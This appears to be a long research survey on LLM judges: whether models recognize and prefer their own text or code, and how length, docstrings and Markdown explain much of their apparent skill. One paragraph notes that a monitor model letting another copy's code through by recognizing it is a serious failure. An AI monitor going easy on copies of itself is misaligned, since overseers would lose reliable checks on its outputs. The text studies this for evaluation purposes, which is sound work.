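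Both models trail the rule by five points, a difference that means little. McNemar's test is the one to use for comparing a judge with a rule on the same items, and it considers only the pairs that exactly one of them gets right. A alone is right on 10 pairs and the rule alone on 20. For B, the counts are 30 and 40. Neither difference is significant (p is about 0.10 and 0.28), so both models match the rule.

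Conflict items are scarce when the rule is strong. GPT-5's solution was shorter than Grok 4 Fast's in only 6 of Barkhordar and Thapa's 238 pairs, far too few for a conclusion. Even with 40 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around B's 75% runs from about 60% to 86%. A researcher can get more conflict items by sampling several texts from each model and selecting pairs in which the usual length order is reversed.

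Gururangan and colleagues used the same idea in 2018. They split each test set into easy items, which their classifier had labeled correctly without the premise, and hard items, which it had not, and tested three leading systems on both. The best system scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They warn that hard items can have regularities of their own. For example, removing every contradiction that contains the word "no" makes the word a sign that the hypothesis is not a contradiction. Conflict items are an extreme case, because a rule that picks the shorter text would score 100% on the 40 pairs above. A high score on conflict items is therefore meaningful only if the judge also does well on the remaining pairs.

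Model B does well on both, but this shows only that it isn't following length. It might still be picking the text with more headings, if headings are unrelated to length in these pairs. The check needs repeating for every rule on the list, or at least for the trained classifier, because the items it gets wrong serve as conflict items for all its features at once.

### What a match shows

Models A and B both match the length rule's accuracy, but only A behaves like the rule, so equal accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses the same method. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports a direct test of this on NLI systems. The researchers took items that a partial-input classifier had labeled correctly and edited the context so that a different label became correct. A system that relied on the same cues as the classifier would have kept its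 old answer. Systems trained on the full input often changed theirs, even though the cues still pointed strongly to the old label. A similar test for a judge would lengthen the rival's text without otherwise changing its style and check whether the judge's choice changes with the length.

If a surface-feature rule outscores the judge, the judge's headline accuracy can't establish that it recognizes its own writing. When a procedure with no access to authorship scores 80%, a judge with no self-knowledge could easily score 75%, and collecting more pairs won't help. The model may still know its own writing, as B perhaps does, but claiming this requires item-level evidence such as the conflict items.

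A judge that beats every rule may still be relying on surface cues, as Codestral's stray markers show. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a more systematic gap. Partial-input baselines miss simple patterns that appear only in the full input, such as a certain word in the premise paired with a certain word in the hypothesis. The rules above have a similar gap because they ignore the question that the texts answer. A judge could beat all of them by choosing the answer that repeats more of the question's wording, which is still a surface cue.

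### Scores below chance

A score below chance does not necessarily mean a complete lack of ability or signal. When *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset on Southeast Asian culture, withheld the premises from two language models, their F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) fell to between 21% and 29%. The paper compares this with a random baseline of 33.3% and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. The conclusion may be right, but the scores are weak support for it. If F1 is an average over three equally common labels, a model that gives every item the same label scores about 17%, so favoring some labels over others could explain the low scores whether or not the hypotheses contain cues.

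As with balanced accuracy, a score far below 50% in a pairwise self-recognition test means that the judge tells the texts apart but labels them the wrong way round. The judge may pick the longer or better-looking text as its own when it tends to write the shorter or plainer one. It may also choose based on an inaccurate description of its own style.

To help separate these habits, researchers can ask the judge two questions about each pair, in separate prompts: which text it wrote, and which text the other model wrote. A judge that always picks the better-looking text will name the same text both times. A judge with a mistaken idea of how each model writes will name different texts and be wrong both times. Random answers would differ on half of the pairs.

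Barkhordar and Thapa ran this check with named models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked which of two solutions came from Claude Haiku 4.5 and then which came from DeepSeek-V3, chose the same solution both times on 90% of items. GPT-5.3-Codex, given code by Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, identified Opus's solution on only 7.8% of items. It gave different answers to the two questions on 75% of items, and on 68% of all items it swapped the two names. The judge may have relied on a stereotype of Claude's style, since Claude Haiku 4.5 puts docstrings in nearly all of its solutions and Opus put them in only 7 of 257. It may instead have attributed the more polished solution to whichever model it took to be stronger. Both explanations imply that the judge could tell the two styles apart.

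### Length as a cue or a confounder

A defender of self-recognition can accept all of this and still object to calling length a confounder. Some models write more than others, and how much a model writes is part of its style. A person who identifies an old essay as their own by its long paragraphs has recognized it. On this view, trimming all texts to the same length removes some of the evidence that a model can legitimately use to recognize its own writing.

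Researchers studying language inference met the same difficulty. Poliak and colleagues distinguish a classifier that relies on world knowledge, which they think may be a legitimate part of understanding language, from one that has learned statistical quirks of the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the word "animal" predicts entailment partly because a dog is an animal. Deleting such items would remove some of the inference the test is meant to measure.

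The objection has force because the length rule depends on the labels. "Choose the longer text" beats "choose the shorter text" only on some pairs of models, and the researcher uses the labels to find out which. A judge might pick the longer text by using information about how long its own outputs tend to be, which the researcher had to get from the labels. If it instead picks the longer text whoever wrote it, it uses no such information and succeeds only because the other model writes shorter texts.

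Changing the opponent separates these two judges. Suppose the model usually writes 200 words. Against an opponent that writes 100, both judges pick the longer text and score well. Against an opponent that writes 400, the judge that uses its own typical length picks the shorter text and still scores well, while the judge that favors length drops below chance. On code, the available results look more like a preference for length. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the shortest solutions of the four models that Barkhordar and Thapa tested against one another. Yet it claimed the longer solution as its own on more than two-thirds of its pairs, and it scored between 29% and 31% against every opponent.

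The objection fully defends only the modest claim that a model can tell its own texts from those of a particular rival, by whatever cue. Panickssery and colleagues use "self-recognition" in a similarly prosaic sense, but their definition covers other authors in general, which a comparison with one convenient rival can't establish. The modest claim can still matter in practice. If a monitor lets another copy's code through because the code is long, the failure is just as serious as if the cue were subtler, although the monitor would also let through long code by anyone else.

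If a model picks out its own text against both wordier and terser models, this supports the stronger claim that it has a rough estimate of how much it tends to write and uses it, but length still explains the success. Showing that a model recognizes its work by anything more than length requires pairs where length doesn't help, either because the two texts are equally long or because the usual difference is reversed.

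## How well length and style alone predict quality verdicts

In tests of self-preference, a judge decides which text is better, so tests of surface rules should measure how well they predict verdicts on quality as well as authorship. Quality verdicts are harder to interpret because longer answers are often better, and a judge that agrees with a length rule may also agree with careful human readers.

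### The longer-answer rule against human preferences

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the rule "choose the longer answer" on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users question two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rule picked the users' favorite 65.1% of the time. They compared the rule with two reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score answers, and with BLEU, an old machine translation metric. BLEU counts the short word sequences that an answer shares with one or more reference answers, and it penalizes answers that are too short.

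| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, but either figure is well above the length rule's score, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 68%. The length rule still gets a little over halfway from 50% to the best score in the table. BLEU isn't a surface rule in the same sense, because references written by strong models contain information about what a good answer includes. BLEU did worse than length when a very small model wrote the reference.

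*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, shows a closer match between a simple method and the judges. It reports 68% accuracy for a logistic regression, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4, and 69% for GPT-4o. This result shows that a small classifier can match the judges, but it doesn't show that length or formatting alone can, because a regression can use more than style.

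Ties often make scores from different datasets impossible to compare. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Annotators compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could call a tie. The best of twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with them on 68.8% of verdicts. A baseline that always gave the most common verdict for each criterion scored 66.0% and beat the other eleven judges, because annotators called a tie on most safety and truthfulness comparisons. On macro-F1, which weights the three possible verdicts equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.4 and the baseline 28.3. The longer-answer rule almost never predicts a tie, so its 65.1% on Chatbot Arena can't be compared with these figures.

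### Length preference in people and judges

In the same dataset, the annotators chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons and the judges in 64.9%. Both figures exclude ties, because the annotators called a tie in about half of their verdicts. Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did.

The difference between judges and people depends on how much the answers differ in length. For overall quality, Mikhailov and colleagues found almost no difference (−0.2 points) when the lengths differed by less than 25%, but judges favored the longer answer by 9.1 points more than people did when it was at least twice as long. The excess was 6.5 points for naturalness and 1.4 for relevance. It was 7.5 to 8.9 points in English, Norwegian, Spanish and Urdu, and close to zero in Hindi and Yoruba once the researchers excluded the three weakest judges. Only one annotator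 labeled each pair, so the study couldn't measure how much two people would have differed.

The judges' preference for length exceeds people's by less than five points on average, so people share most of it. Only the excess is a bias if a judge is meant to predict human preferences, but the shared part may be a bias too if the judge is meant to find the correct answer. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) warn in *JudgeBench* that on hard problems human evaluators may choose the longer or more plausible answer over the correct one.

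Length bias also varies between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found it in three of its four models but not in Skywork. A study of self-preference therefore needs to measure length preference in the judges it uses.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark that ranks chatbots by their answers to 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares the chatbot's answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot's win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring its answer. At first the benchmark did not correct for length, because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers in the data the designers analyzed. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise a model's score by making it wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024)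 reports that the baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It has three steps.

1. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts. With a fixed baseline, the formula is

 P(model wins) = logistic(θ + φ·tanh(Δ/σ) + ψ·γ)

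Here logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. θ measures how strong the model is relative to the baseline. Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. φ measures how much length affects the verdict, and tanh levels off, so extra length has less effect as the difference grows. γ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ measures how much that difficulty affects this model compared with the baseline.

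2. Set Δ to zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the length term disappears.

3. Compute the remaining probability, logistic(θ + ψ·γ), for every instruction and take the average.

Suppose θ is −0.4, φ is 1 and the instruction term is zero. If the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, its predicted win rate is logistic(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Removing the length term lowers this to logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model is no longer predicted to beat the baseline. If its answers were three standard deviations longer, the uncorrected win rate would rise only to 64%.

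The corrected score keeps useful properties of a win rate. A baseline compared with itself still gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns 40% into 60%. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the instructions once, from all models, and fit the other terms for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the scores of the others.

The correction greatly reduced the effect of asking for short or long answers. The baseline model's win rate now ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, computed over 38 models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The closer agreement suggests that the uncorrected judge gave length more weight than Arena users did. Those users also favor longer answers, so the correction may not have removed all influence of length.

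Correcting for length also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut all of a model's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the altered answers scored 3.7% without the correction and 25.9% with it. A mild penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected score to 12.2%.

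They also tried a simpler method, which averages the win rate on instructions where the model's answer is longer with the win rate where it is shorter. This is equivalent to averaging accuracy on conflict items with accuracy on the remaining items. The simpler method's correlation with the Arena was 0.95, but the truncation trick raised its score by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 points under the regression. When one of the two groups contains only a few unusual items, those items count for half of the result.

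The corrected score became known as AlpacaEval 2, and *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on training models from preferences, used it for its evaluations. Length can still influence the score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length the prompt asked for.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, object that a judge may favor long answers because of the information in them. They treat an answer's quality as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They measure information mass by conditional entropy, which is roughly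 how much of the answer can't be predicted from the question.

In a test of this idea, GPT-4 answered under various instructions and judged the results against its ordinary answers. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length but added no information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. GPT-4 was therefore not simply choosing the longer text. Repetition is easy to notice, though, so these results don't rule out a preference for more fluent padding.

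Hu and colleagues' alternative to the regression, AdapAlpaca, compares each test answer with a reference answer in the same length range. GPT-4 wrote five sets of references, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000 words. Hu and colleagues had people judge three kinds of GPT-4 answers against AlpacaEval's original references and against the length-matched ones. One kind, the "enhanced" answers, came from a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic.

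| Win rate of GPT-4's answers | Concise | Detailed | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, original references | 10.8% | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 judge, original references | 16.0% | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4 judge, length-controlled | 35.2% | 54.1% | 49.4% |
| People, matched references | 29.6% | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4 judge, matched references | 28.4% | 55.4% | 57.8% |

On matched references, the judge's win rates were within about one point of the human win rates. The length-controlled score differed from the human verdicts on those references by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. Hu and colleagues call the score unreliable because it differs from the human verdicts on the original references by 7 to 24 points. That comparison is unfair because the score is meant to estimate the result at equal length, so it should differ from verdicts on answers of unequal length.

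The length-controlled score still makes one important error. It ranks the enhanced answers below the detailed ones, while people rank them above on both sets of references. When a prompt makes answers both longer and better, the regression probably cannot separate the effect of length on the judge's score from the effect of content, so it removes some of each.

Matching also has problems. Two answers in the same range can still differ greatly in length, since the lowest range includes both 50-word and 190-word answers. A new reference may also be better or worse than the old one for reasons other than length. GPT-4 wrote both the references and the test answers, and it was also the judge.

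In the table, going from concise to detailed answers raised the win rate on the original references by 50.8 points when people judged and 49.9 points when GPT-4 did. On these answers, GPT-4 favored length no more than people did, unlike most judges in the *PRIMEAPE* comparison.

Length preferences also affect models trained on quality verdicts. *A Long Way to Go*, a 2023 paper by Singhal and others, examined how length correlates with reward in training from human feedback, and Dubois and colleagues cite it for the effect of length on both human and model judgments. Hu and colleagues measured the effect of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, on three sizes of the Tülu 2 model. For the smallest model, average answer length rose from 204 to 283 words, and the win rate rose by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval but by only 3.2 points against references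 matched for length. For the largest, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained after matching for length.

### Padding and truncation

A judge may favor a longer text because the extra material is useful to the reader, or because it is biased toward length regardless of usefulness. Distinguishing the two requires testing the judge on pairs in which the extra text matters and pairs in which it adds little.

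*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) uses three sets of answer pairs. In the 50 expansion pairs, one answer elaborates on the other without adding facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The longer answers average 178 words and the shorter ones 64. In the 25 truncation pairs, one answer is complete and the other is the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one is better. The formatting pairs present the same content in Markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and in plain prose. In the table, the expansion and formatting scores are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so zero means no preference.

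| Judge | Longer answer, expansion pairs | Complete answer, truncation pairs | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

Soumik still lists a preference for concise answers in all models among the paper's main claims, but the corrected results contradict this. An earlier analysis scored expansion pairs by which answer came first, although the longer one came first in only 34 of the 50. Once Soumik scored them by actual length, three of the five judges clearly favored the longer answer. Only Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter one, by a net six pairs out of 50, which could be chance.

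The truncation results are hard to interpret alone, because the longer-answer rule would score 100% on those pairs. The scores of Llama and the two Gemini models could therefore reflect length as easily as completeness. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, however, picked the complete answer almost every time and did not favor length on the expansion pairs, so they seem to distinguish answers that are short but complete from those that are missing something.

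Even this result depends on the prompt. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before deciding, GPT-4o's preference on expansion pairs went from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Some readers might also find the elaborations helpful. Soumik did not have people judge the expansion pairs, so the assumption that a fair verdict is a tie is untested.

### Formatting

Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama. Soumik showed each formatting pair in both orders, so position can't explain the result. To check whether Markdown makes answers easier to read, two annotators, one of them Soumik, judged 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. With two annotators, the human figure is only a rough estimate, but four of the five judges chose Markdown much more often, on 73% to 97% of the same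 pairs. GPT-4o chose it on 53%.

The preference for Markdown varies considerably by subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose Markdown every time. On creative writing, Claude showed no net preference, and GPT-4o favored plain prose. Part of the preference on technical questions may be justified, since headings and lists can help a reader follow a calculation.

Soumik recommends normalizing formatting before judging or telling judges to ignore it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. The same instruction raised GPT-4o's and Claude's scores on expansion pairs, so a prompt that reduces one bias needs to be tested for its effect on the other.

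### Tests on which the shortcut fails

Researchers can also design a benchmark so that judges can rely less on style. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from difficult questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o and kept questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. This produced 350 pairs in which both answers come from the same model and have a similar style. The two answers can still differ in length, so a length baseline is worth computing here too.

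In 2024, many strong judges, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing on JudgeBench. A judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that flipped a coin for each verdict would get both right on 25% of pairs, while one that consistently followed an irrelevant feature would score about 50%. A score near 50% could therefore reflect a stable preference for something unrelated to correctness. Some of the difficulty was specific to GPT-4o, which had to judge answers to questions it couldn't reliably answer itself.

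*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortcut in models that judge answers to questions about images. The paper calls an answer more informative if it offers more explanation, context or detail, whether or not what it adds is true. One example asks for the name of a park. The correct answer is that the image doesn't show the name, but the judge prefers an answer that invents one. When asked the question directly, the same model correctly replies that it can't tell.

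GPT-4o labeled the more informative answer in each pair from the text alone. On the main benchmark, people had preferred the more informative answer in 68% of pairs. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with them on 85.3% of those pairs and on only 26.3% of the rest. Its overall accuracy was 66.5%, so always choosing the more informative answer would have done slightly better. None of the eight judges scored above 67.6%. When Zou and colleagues rebalanced the pairs so that the less informative answer was right in half of them, accuracy fell to around 55%. GPT-4o lost only one point when it didn't see the image.

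GPT-4o labeled which answer in each pair was more informative, and this may exaggerate its result as a judge because its labels could overlap with its verdicts. But other judges showed large gaps too. The judging prompt listed depth and level of detail among the criteria, so the judges were partly following instructions. The human annotators had the same criteria and still rejected informative answers that were wrong.

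Length explains only part of the effect. When Zou and colleagues restricted the test to pairs of nearly equal length, the gap in GPT-4o's accuracy between the two kinds of pairs shrank from 59.0 points to 44.6. The gap also shrank, but stayed large, for the other three judges they tested this way. Matching lengths, as AdapAlpaca does, would leave most of this bias in place.

The paper's remedy is to have the judge correct both answers against the image, merge them into a reference, and compare the original answers with it before choosing. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.3% to 90.1% on pairs where the more informative answer was right. On pairs where it was wrong, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still less than half.

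## A worked case: models asked to recognize and judge their own code

Style is easier to separate from quality in code than in prose, because two programs can look different but behave identically, and tests show whether each one works. Barkhordar and Thapa used this advantage to study whether language models recognize and favor their own code. They scored simple rules on the same pairs as the judges, which makes their work a useful template for similar studies.

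### Benchmarks, models and questions

The solutions come from three Python benchmarks: 257 short exercises from MBPP, 164 function-writing problems from HumanEval and 150 data analysis problems from DS-1000. Five core models attempted all of them, and seven more attempted only MBPP. The researchers then asked four questions:

- Which of these two solutions did you write?
- Did you write this solution?
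- Which of these two solutions did a named model write? (The judge need not be either author.)
- Which of these two solutions is better? (The prompt doesn't mention authors.)

All the two-solution tests use MBPP. The MBPP prompt allowed comments but didn't ask for them, so each model kept its usual style. The other two prompts asked for docstrings or comments, which made the models' styles more alike.

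| Core model | MBPP solutions with a docstring | Comments per solution | Lines per solution | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 1.00 | 18.2 | 74.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 2.55 | 19.6 | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 1.30 | 15.2 | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | 0.33 | 8.5 | 72.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 17% | 0.08 | 7.3 | 69.6% |

GPT-5, Gemini and Claude Haiku write long, documented code, while DeepSeek and Grok write short code that mostly lacks docstrings. All five solve about the same share of problems, so a judge can't easily tell them apart by correctness.

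For the two-solution tests, Barkhordar and Thapa scored seven rules. Two pick by length (the longer solution or the shorter), two by whether a solution has a docstring, and two by whether it has type hints. The seventh picks the solution with more lines of comments. They also trained the short-string classifier described earlier.

### Picking one's own solution from a pair

Each cell below gives a judge's accuracy at picking its own solution. The figure in parentheses is the share of pairs in which that solution was longer.

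| Judge | vs. DeepSeek | vs. Grok | vs. Gemini | vs. Claude Haiku | vs. GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.8% (94%) | 81.9% (97%) | 45.1% (47%) | 47.9% (67%) | – |
| Claude Haiku | 83.9% (89%) | – | 39.5% (25%) | – | 31.5% (33%) |
| Gemini | 81.2% (95%) | – | – | 64.1% (75%) | 50.0% (53%) |
| Grok | – | – | – | – | 41.1% (2%) |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 29.3% (5%) | 31.0% (11%) | 30.5% (6%) |

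GPT-5 scored lower than two simple rules at telling its own code from Grok's. It was right in 81.9% of pairs, while choosing the longer solution scored 97.5% and choosing the solution with a docstring scored 91.8%, so beating the 50% expected from chance is not strong evidence of self-recognition. In 199 pairs, only GPT-5's solution had a docstring, and GPT-5 chose it 85.4% of the time. In the other 39, both solutions had one, and GPT-5 was right on about 25, which could be luck.

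The same judge can score far above chance against one opponent and far below it against another. Claude Haiku picked its own solution in 83.9% of pairs with DeepSeek and 31.5% of pairs with GPT-5. Across the 14 results, accuracy correlates at r = 0.93 with how often the judge's own solution is longer. The results share judges and problems, so Barkhordar and Thapa treat the correlation as descriptive, but it stays between 0.90 and 0.96 when they leave out any one judge.

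The slope is 0.54, so accuracy rises by about half a point for each extra point in the share of longer solutions. The slope would be 2p − 1 under the earlier formula for a judge that picks the longer text with probability p, so 0.54 corresponds to picking the longer solution 77% of the time. In 12 of the 14 results, judges picked the longer solution on 59–87% of pairs.

Each pair of models appears in the table twice, once with each model as judge, which allows a further check. If both judges always picked the same solution, their accuracies would add up to 100%, and the table would average 50%. The actual average is 52.6%. The largest excess comes from GPT-5 and Grok, whose accuracies add up to 123%. Some of that excess could be recognition, but it would also arise if GPT-5 favored documented code more strongly than Grok did.

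A model can also score exactly 50% and still have a preference. Gemini scored 50.0% against GPT-5, the rate expected from guessing, but it picked the longer solution in 61% of pairs. Its accuracy was 60.6% when its own solution was longer and 38.1% when it was shorter. These average to about 50% because Gemini's solution was longer in about half of the pairs.

Position doesn't explain the pattern. Gemini chose the solution shown first in 75% of its pairs with GPT-5, and DeepSeek chose it in only 29%. But averaging each judge's accuracy over the two positions changes no result by more than 1.5 points.

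The wording of the question matters more. With a paraphrased question, Claude Haiku's accuracy against GPT-5 rose from 31.5% to 39.0% and DeepSeek's from 30.5% to 40.2%, both still below chance. DeepSeek chose the same solution under both wordings on only 57% of pairs. Claude Haiku's accuracy on the original wording was still 31.5% when the test was repeated six months later.

### Length or documentation

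Longer solutions in this study are usually also the documented ones, so a correlation with length could be due to docstrings. GPT-5's results suggest this. Against Claude Haiku and Gemini, which document their code as GPT-5 does, it picked the longer solution about half the time and scored slightly below 50%. It did well only against the two models that usually omit docstrings.

Claude Haiku, by contrast, chose the longer solution in 69% of its pairs with GPT-5, where nearly every solution has a docstring. It picked GPT-5's solution 77.8% of the time when that was longer, but its own only 50.6% of the time when its own was longer. GPT-5's type hints may account for the difference, since Claude's solutions usually lack them. A rule of choosing the solution without type hints would have identified Claude's code in 76.1% of these pairs.

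Length probably matters independently for some judges. In six of the 14 results, both the judge and its opponent document nearly everything, and accuracy still correlates with length at about 0.86 across those six. Six results are too few to give that number much weight.

In a few pairs, a usually wordy judge wrote the shorter solution. GPT-5's code was shorter than DeepSeek's in 13 pairs, and GPT-5 picked its own in 11 of them. Gemini's code was also shorter than DeepSeek's in 13 pairs, and Gemini picked its own in 10. A judge that always picked the longer solution would have chosen DeepSeek's. Either recognition or a preference for some other feature could explain these choices, and normalization, described below, gives a better test.

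### One solution at a time

In the individual format, each judge saw all of its own solutions and all those of two other core models, so a third of the items were its own. These are the results on MBPP:

| Judge | "Yes" to own code | "Yes" to others' code | Balanced accuracy | Raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 61.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 0% | 2% | 49.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini | 88% | 80% | 53.8% | 42.5% |
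| Grok | 76% | 72% | 51.9% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek | 38% | 29% | 54.4% | 58.8% |

Claude Haiku has the highest raw accuracy and Gemini the lowest, but Gemini has slightly higher balanced accuracy than Claude Haiku. Claude Haiku almost never labeled a solution as its own, and its raw accuracy was just below the 66.7% that a judge would get by always answering "no". Across all three benchmarks, raw accuracy ranges from 38% to 67% and balanced accuracy only from 49% to 58%, so most of the spread in raw accuracy comes from how often a model answers "yes".

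Only two of the 15 results stay above chance after the Holm correction, both for Grok. On HumanEval, Grok labeled 97% of its own solutions and 89% of the others as its own, for a balanced accuracy of 54.0%. On DS-1000, the rates were 89% and 72%, for a balanced accuracy of 58.2%. Grok may recognize something in its own code, but a length cutoff might do as well. The researchers scored their rules only on pairs, so these two results have no baseline.

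GPT-5 never answered "yes" in 1,668 items. It declined to answer 5–10% of the time, usually explaining that it couldn't know whether it had generated the code. Because its other answers were all "no", its balanced accuracy is 50% by definition, and the replies can't show whether its own code is more familiar to it than other code. The probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" could have shown this, but the study recorded only the replies.

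### Matching code to a named author

Asking a judge about named models tests whether it can recognize how different models write. Barkhordar and Thapa tested 17 combinations of a judge, a pair of authors and a target whose solution the judge had to find.

Claude Haiku and DeepSeek were the easiest pair to tell apart. Grok-Code-Fast-1, a coding model, found Claude's solution 81.6% of the time and DeepSeek's 69.0%. The length rule scored 89.0% for either target. Gemini scored 77.3% when asked for Claude's solution and 27.1% when asked for DeepSeek's, because it usually picked the same solution for both names.

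In one case, a model clearly beat every rule. Given pairs of solutions by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, GPT-5.3-Codex identified Gemini's 76.2% of the time. The best rule scored only 52.9%, since both models write long, documented code. GPT-5.3-Codex is related to GPT-5, so it may have recognized GPT-5's style and picked the other solution. The trained classifier separated this pair perfectly, so the code did contain stylistic differences to recognize. Grok-Code-Fast-1 scored 40.4% on the same pairs, significantly below chance.

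Scores were also below chance for every judge and target in two other model pairs, one of which is Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. GPT-5.3-Codex found Opus's solution only 7.8% of the time and swapped the two names on 68% of solution pairs. It found Gemini's solution 31.1% of the time, mostly because it picked that solution for both names on another 24% of pairs. Nearly all of Gemini's solutions here have docstrings and nearly all of Opus's lack them, so in both cases the judge attributed the documented solution to Opus.

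The second pair was Qwen3-Coder-Next and MiMo-V2-Pro, whose styles differ much less. Three judges scored between 39.7% and 43.3% across five runs. When GPT-5 was asked to identify each author in turn, it swapped them on 44% of pairs and got both right on 26%. Random answers would produce each of these results 25% of the time.

Swaps like these must come from a belief about the named models, either about their style or about which of them is stronger. The study can't separate these two explanations, but pairing a Claude model with a rival that the judge rates more highly could. The judge would still assign the docstrings to Claude if it were relying on a belief about Claude's style, but would assign them to the rival if it were relying on a belief about strength.

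Averaging a judge's scores for the two authors in a pair removes any preference that doesn't depend on the authors' names. Gemini's scores of 77.3% and 27.1% average 52.2%, which is close to chance. GPT-5.3-Codex's scores of 7.8% and 31.1% average 19.5%, well below chance, so it clearly distinguishes the two styles. Averaging across different pairs can mislead, because a pair that the judge labels backwards can cancel one that it labels correctly.

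### The name-order error

The named-author results come from a corrected prompt. The researchers had randomized the order of the solutions, but an early version of the prompt listed the authors' names in that same order, so a judge could score 100% without reading any code.

Eight of the ten runs with this error scored 86–99%. GPT-5, for example, found DeepSeek's solution in 98.8% of its pairs with Claude Haiku. The other two runs scored 19.9% and 31.0%. Barkhordar and Thapa suggest that those judges applied the shortcut in reverse, but the judges may instead have picked the documented solution whichever author they were asked to find. Both scored above 92% when the target was the wordier of the same two authors.

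The usual checks would have missed the mistake. Comparing accuracy between target positions A and B shows nothing unusual, because the shortcut works equally well in both. The seven rules use only the code, so they can't reveal a clue in the prompt. One warning sign was that four of the runs on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek scored above the best rule's 89.0%, though only GPT-5's 98.8% was far above it. Randomizing the order of the names independently of the order of the solutions fixes the problem.

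### Normalizing the code

Correlations with length and docstrings don't prove that the judges used them. Barkhordar and Thapa therefore removed the surface differences and asked the same questions again. Their program deletes docstrings, comments and type hints, renames local variables and parameters to v0, v1 and so on, and rewrites the code in a standard layout. It would turn this invented function

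```python
def count_long_words(words: list[str], limit: int = 5) -> int:
    """Count words with more than `limit` letters."""
    total = 0
    for word in words:
        # Hyphens are not letters
        if len(word.replace("-", "")) > limit:
            total += 1
    return total
```

into this one:

```python
def count_long_words(v0, v1=5):
    v2 = 0
    for v3 in v0:
        if len(v3.replace('-', '')) > v1:
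            v2 += 1
    return v2
```

The function keeps its name because the benchmark's tests call it. Text in quotation marks also stays, so a model's characteristic error messages remain.

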